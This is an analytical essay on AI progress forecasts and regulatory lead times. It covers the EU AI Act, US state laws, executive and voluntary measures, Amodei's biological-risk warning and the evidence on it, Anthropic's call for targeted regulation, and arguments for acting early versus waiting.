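Since 2020, the larger errors have mostly been about results, and many of them made AI seem further away than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had also expected too little. But company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

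These forecasters were all predicting the same period of unexpectedly fast progress, so their errors are not independent evidence that the next forecast will also be too slow. Moravec made the opposite error, expecting progress too early, and a forecaster who corrects for the recent misses by making every date earlier could repeat it.

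## How much time do governments need, and what became of earlier deadlines?

To decide when to start writing rules for a dangerous model, a government needs to know both when the model will arrive and how long the rules will take. The second is the lead time, L in the original formula, which runs from a proposal to rules that developers have to follow. Past rules give a rough idea of its length.

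### From proposal to rules in force

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later, in August 2025. At 5-fold growth a year, training compute increases roughly 1,000-fold in that time. The actual increase was similar. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 1,700 times as much.

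But EU lawmakers spent only part of those four years on general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from the final agreement in December 2023. The lead time from that agreement was 20 months, enough for training compute to grow about 14-fold. Developers faced no fines under these rules until August 2026, so the lead time to enforceable rules was a year longer.

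The Act's duties for high-risk uses have taken longer still. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline and only eight months after the Commission proposed it, so the EU can change a law quickly to give companies more time.

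American states have moved faster. California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. Counting from SB 53's introduction understates the time California needed, because the bill followed the vetoed SB 1047, which dates from February 2024, 23 months before SB 53 took effect. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and those audits start in 2028.

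The table shows how much training compute would grow during each of these delays at a rate of 5-fold a year. It includes two measures that are not statutes, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and a voluntary agreement that the White House reached with AI companies in 2026.

| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Lead time | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose duties | First proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 months | 1,000-fold |
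| AI Act, general-purpose duties | Final agreement, December 2023 | August 2025 | 20 months | 14-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 19-fold |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits | Signature, July 2026 | 2028 | 18 months or more | at least 11-fold |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 5-fold |
| Executive Order 14110 | Signature, October 2023 | First reports due, January 2024 | 3 months | 1.5-fold |
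| White House accord | Signature, September 2026 | First deadline, December 2026 | 3 months | 1.5-fold |

The last column shows how much the compute used in the largest training runs would grow while officials work if the trend continues, not how much more dangerous models would become.

The table also makes legislation look faster than it is, because it includes only attempts that succeeded and so leaves out the cases where L is longest. The British government promised a frontier AI bill for 2025, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes, but the year ended without one. In China, a draft of a comprehensive AI law has circulated since 2023.

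The quick laws also require less. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which takes much less preparation than an audit or a licence. If a danger requires a regulator who can stop a release, governments will probably need more than a year of lead time.

### Executive orders and voluntary commitments

A president can act much faster than a legislature. Executive Order 14110 gave the government 90 days to start collecting reports from developers, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that many rules written under the order stayed in place after the revocation, until the agencies responsible rescinded them. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up the day after releasing the order, still exists as CAISI.

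Companies can make voluntary commitments faster still, since nobody has to write a regulation first. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires any.

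It is too early to say whether they will. The accord is just over two months old, and a commitment gets harder to keep when it costs money that competitors don't have to spend. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's software for detecting and blocking answers about biological weapons, which in some models accounts for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. He worries that companies will drop such filters to save money, and notes that no law requires the filters.

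Statutes are the slowest of these measures but generally the hardest to abandon, because repealing one takes another vote. They are easier to delay than to repeal, as the high-risk duties show. A government that expects a danger within a year could reasonably start with an order or an agreement while it works on a law, but until the law took effect it would be relying on the next president to keep the order or on the companies to keep to the agreement.

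### Amodei's two to three years

Some warnings have named a period, so they can be checked. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that AI could soon make large-scale biological attacks possible for many more people. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that is not in textbooks or on Google. He said that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could supply all the missing steps unless developers added safeguards.

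He based this partly on six months of testing, in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts found that models could already fill in some of the steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He also cited how fast the inputs to AI were growing. The number of chips used to train a model was rising 2- to 5-fold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year.

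Multiplying those rates together gives growth in effective compute of 5.7-fold to 20-fold a year, which could mean a 32-fold to 8,000-fold increase over the stated two to three years. But the testimony doesn't include F, the effective compute the missing steps would need, and without it a growth rate can't be converted into a date. The two-to-three-year estimate must have come mainly from the experts' judgement of how close the models already were, and Amodei offered the details only in private briefings.

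The warning looked more plausible as the period approached. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping to make weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. The following month, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models from mid-2025 might already have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, could get through the whole process with their help. By his own account, then, the models were close to that point halfway through the period but had not clearly reached it.

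*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with less alarming results. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their biology filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

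With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes Amodei's doubling but not his tripling.

Participants may also have failed for reasons that no longer apply. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials for one of the tasks but only 12 completed it, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method, so their success rate was 41%. Many of the others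 had failed after bad advice from the AI. The paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the AI's mistakes.

AI already helped a lot on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with novices. This is strong evidence about knowledge, but it doesn't cover the manual skills that the laboratory trial was meant to test.

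No attack of the kind Amodei described is publicly known. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. Anthropic (2026) included five cases of biological misuse that it had disrupted in a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. All five involved research with possible weapons applications, and Anthropic did not claim that the users meant harm.

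This is weak evidence about whether the warning was right, because Amodei was describing what models could do without safeguards, and the leading companies added safeguards. Open-weight models come closer to having none. Given their usual lag, the best of them in July 2026 may have been about as capable as the models that worried him in January, but nobody has published a laboratory trial with them. Amodei also gave no probability, so even after a clear result, people could disagree about what counts as a substantial risk. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that, at about the time he said, developers became concerned enough about biology to pay for precautions.

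### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, and said the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". The period ended in late April 2026. A recommendation can't turn out true or false as a forecast can, but this one implied that serious risks would arrive around then or soon afterwards, and that governments still had time to act before they did.

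The post relied on benchmarks and calculated nothing from compute. On the software test SWE-bench, the best score it cited had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, scores had risen from 39% to 77% in ten months, close to the 81% that human experts scored. Anthropic conceded that frontier models still gave people trying to make weapons only a small advantage over existing tools, but said the advantage was growing rapidly.

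Like the Senate testimony, the post doesn't connect any particular score to a particular danger, so the scores can't explain why the deadline was eighteen months rather than twelve or thirty. A likely explanation is Anthropic's earlier prediction, which the post mentions, that real risks would arise within two to three years. April 2026 falls inside that period.

Governments did some of what Anthropic asked. It wanted developers to publish safety policies and test results, and by April 2026 California required published safety frameworks and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI had begun. New York had passed the RAISE Act, but it was not yet in force. Governments did much less to meet Anthropic's requests for a way to check what companies published and for stronger incentives for safeguards that work. Anthropic had doubted that Congress would act fast enough and suggested the states as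 a fallback, which is roughly what happened.

Anthropic's warning got the timing of the risk nearly right, at least for hacking. The company announced Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release, about three weeks before the eighteen months ended. One accurate prediction doesn't show that the method was sound. Because Anthropic built the model, it also had unusual influence over whether its warning came true on time.

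It is harder to say whether the window closed. Governments kept acting. Illinois passed its audit law in July, and the White House signed its accord in September. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that policymakers had become unusually willing to act, partly because everyone could now see the risks. This made it easier to pass a law, but by then it was too late for one to come before the first dangerous hacking model.

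### Barnett's case for acting before the danger is visible

A government that is late with a reporting law can still pass one. Barnett is concerned that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development at all, which would be harder to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on the most advanced AI, but the argument is meant for governments that have not decided whether they want a halt. Barnett examines what would have to stay true for a halt to remain possible.

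The plan Barnett has in mind would ban training runs above a set size, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and restrict research that would let developers get round the limit. Rival countries would need to be able to check one another. The plan depends on preventing anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

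Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose this option and judges how reversible each would be. Four look reversible, such as political pressure from AI companies or a refusal to accept foreign inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, including chips spreading to places where no one can track them and society coming to depend on AI. The other five would be almost impossible. They include better algorithms, which nobody can unlearn, and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

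Nobody can say where the limit lies for any of these. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model exists what it will be able to do. A government that waits for a clear signal may therefore get it too late. Barnett counts a model that could automate AI research as dangerous because it could produce dangerous successors, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a model may not be far off.

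Barnett recommends measures to keep the option open and considers their cost fairly small. Governments would locate AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring chips, and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. They would also start talking to rivals about how to verify an agreement. The START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites, suggest that countries can accept intrusive checks without trusting each other.

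This is a good argument for cheap preparations, but it doesn't show how much a government should be willing to pay. The same reasoning would have applied in 2020 and will apply in any later year in which the option still exists, so it is a reason to act soon but doesn't set a deadline. It also can't rule out that a point of no return has already passed. Some of the measures may also cost more than the paper allows for. For example, requiring every new chip to prove its location before it works would affect many buyers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

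### The case for waiting

The opposite worry is that governments will regulate the wrong thing early on and then find the rules hard to change. Amodei, who asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in 2023, later gave this as a reason Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws instead. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

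Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy. Amodei writes that when the company set requirements for future models, it was likely to find that unimportant rules took up 95% of the compliance work while some of the largest risks were left out. A legislature with the same problem would have to pass another law to correct it, whereas a company can revise its own policy.

The AI Act provides some support for waiting. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 draft within a year, the law would have placed no duties on the models behind ChatGPT. The slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to notice those models. Even the later text is partly out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that the Act refers to general-purpose "models", although the risk may increasingly come from the systems and agents that companies build around them, and that the code of practice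 has had to fill the gap.

The record is less clear on whether early rules are hard to undo. Trump ended an executive order in a day, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties in eight months. But correcting a rule without weakening it has proved difficult, as with the Commission's long delay in updating its compute threshold. Lawmakers worried about writing the wrong target into law should therefore focus mainly on how a rule gets updated.

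Waiting while transparency laws take effect is also supposed to produce better evidence, but no disclosure law produced the evidence Amodei cites most prominently, Mythos Preview. It came from Anthropic's work on its own model. SB 53 had taken effect only in January 2026, a few months before he decided that the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding rules. He now wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for dangers in hacking, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block a release. He thinks governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology. If Congress had taken up his proposal in mid-2026 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the rules would apply in mid-2027. At the pace of the AI Act, they would apply in late 2030.

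In its 2024 post, Anthropic also argues that delay can lead to bad law, because governments that wait for a crisis tend to legislate in a panic. This weakens the case for waiting, even for people who mainly want to avoid clumsy rules.

Barnett and Amodei reach different conclusions, but both favour early measures that collect information and keep later choices open, and both want tight control of the chip supply. They disagree about whether a government can safely wait for evidence of a danger before it restricts the models that cause it. Waiting was more or less safe with Mythos Preview, because the capability appeared first at a company that held the model back, and defenders got several months to prepare. If the capability had first appeared in an open-weight model, or if someone had stolen the weights, the danger would have arrived at the same time as the evidence.
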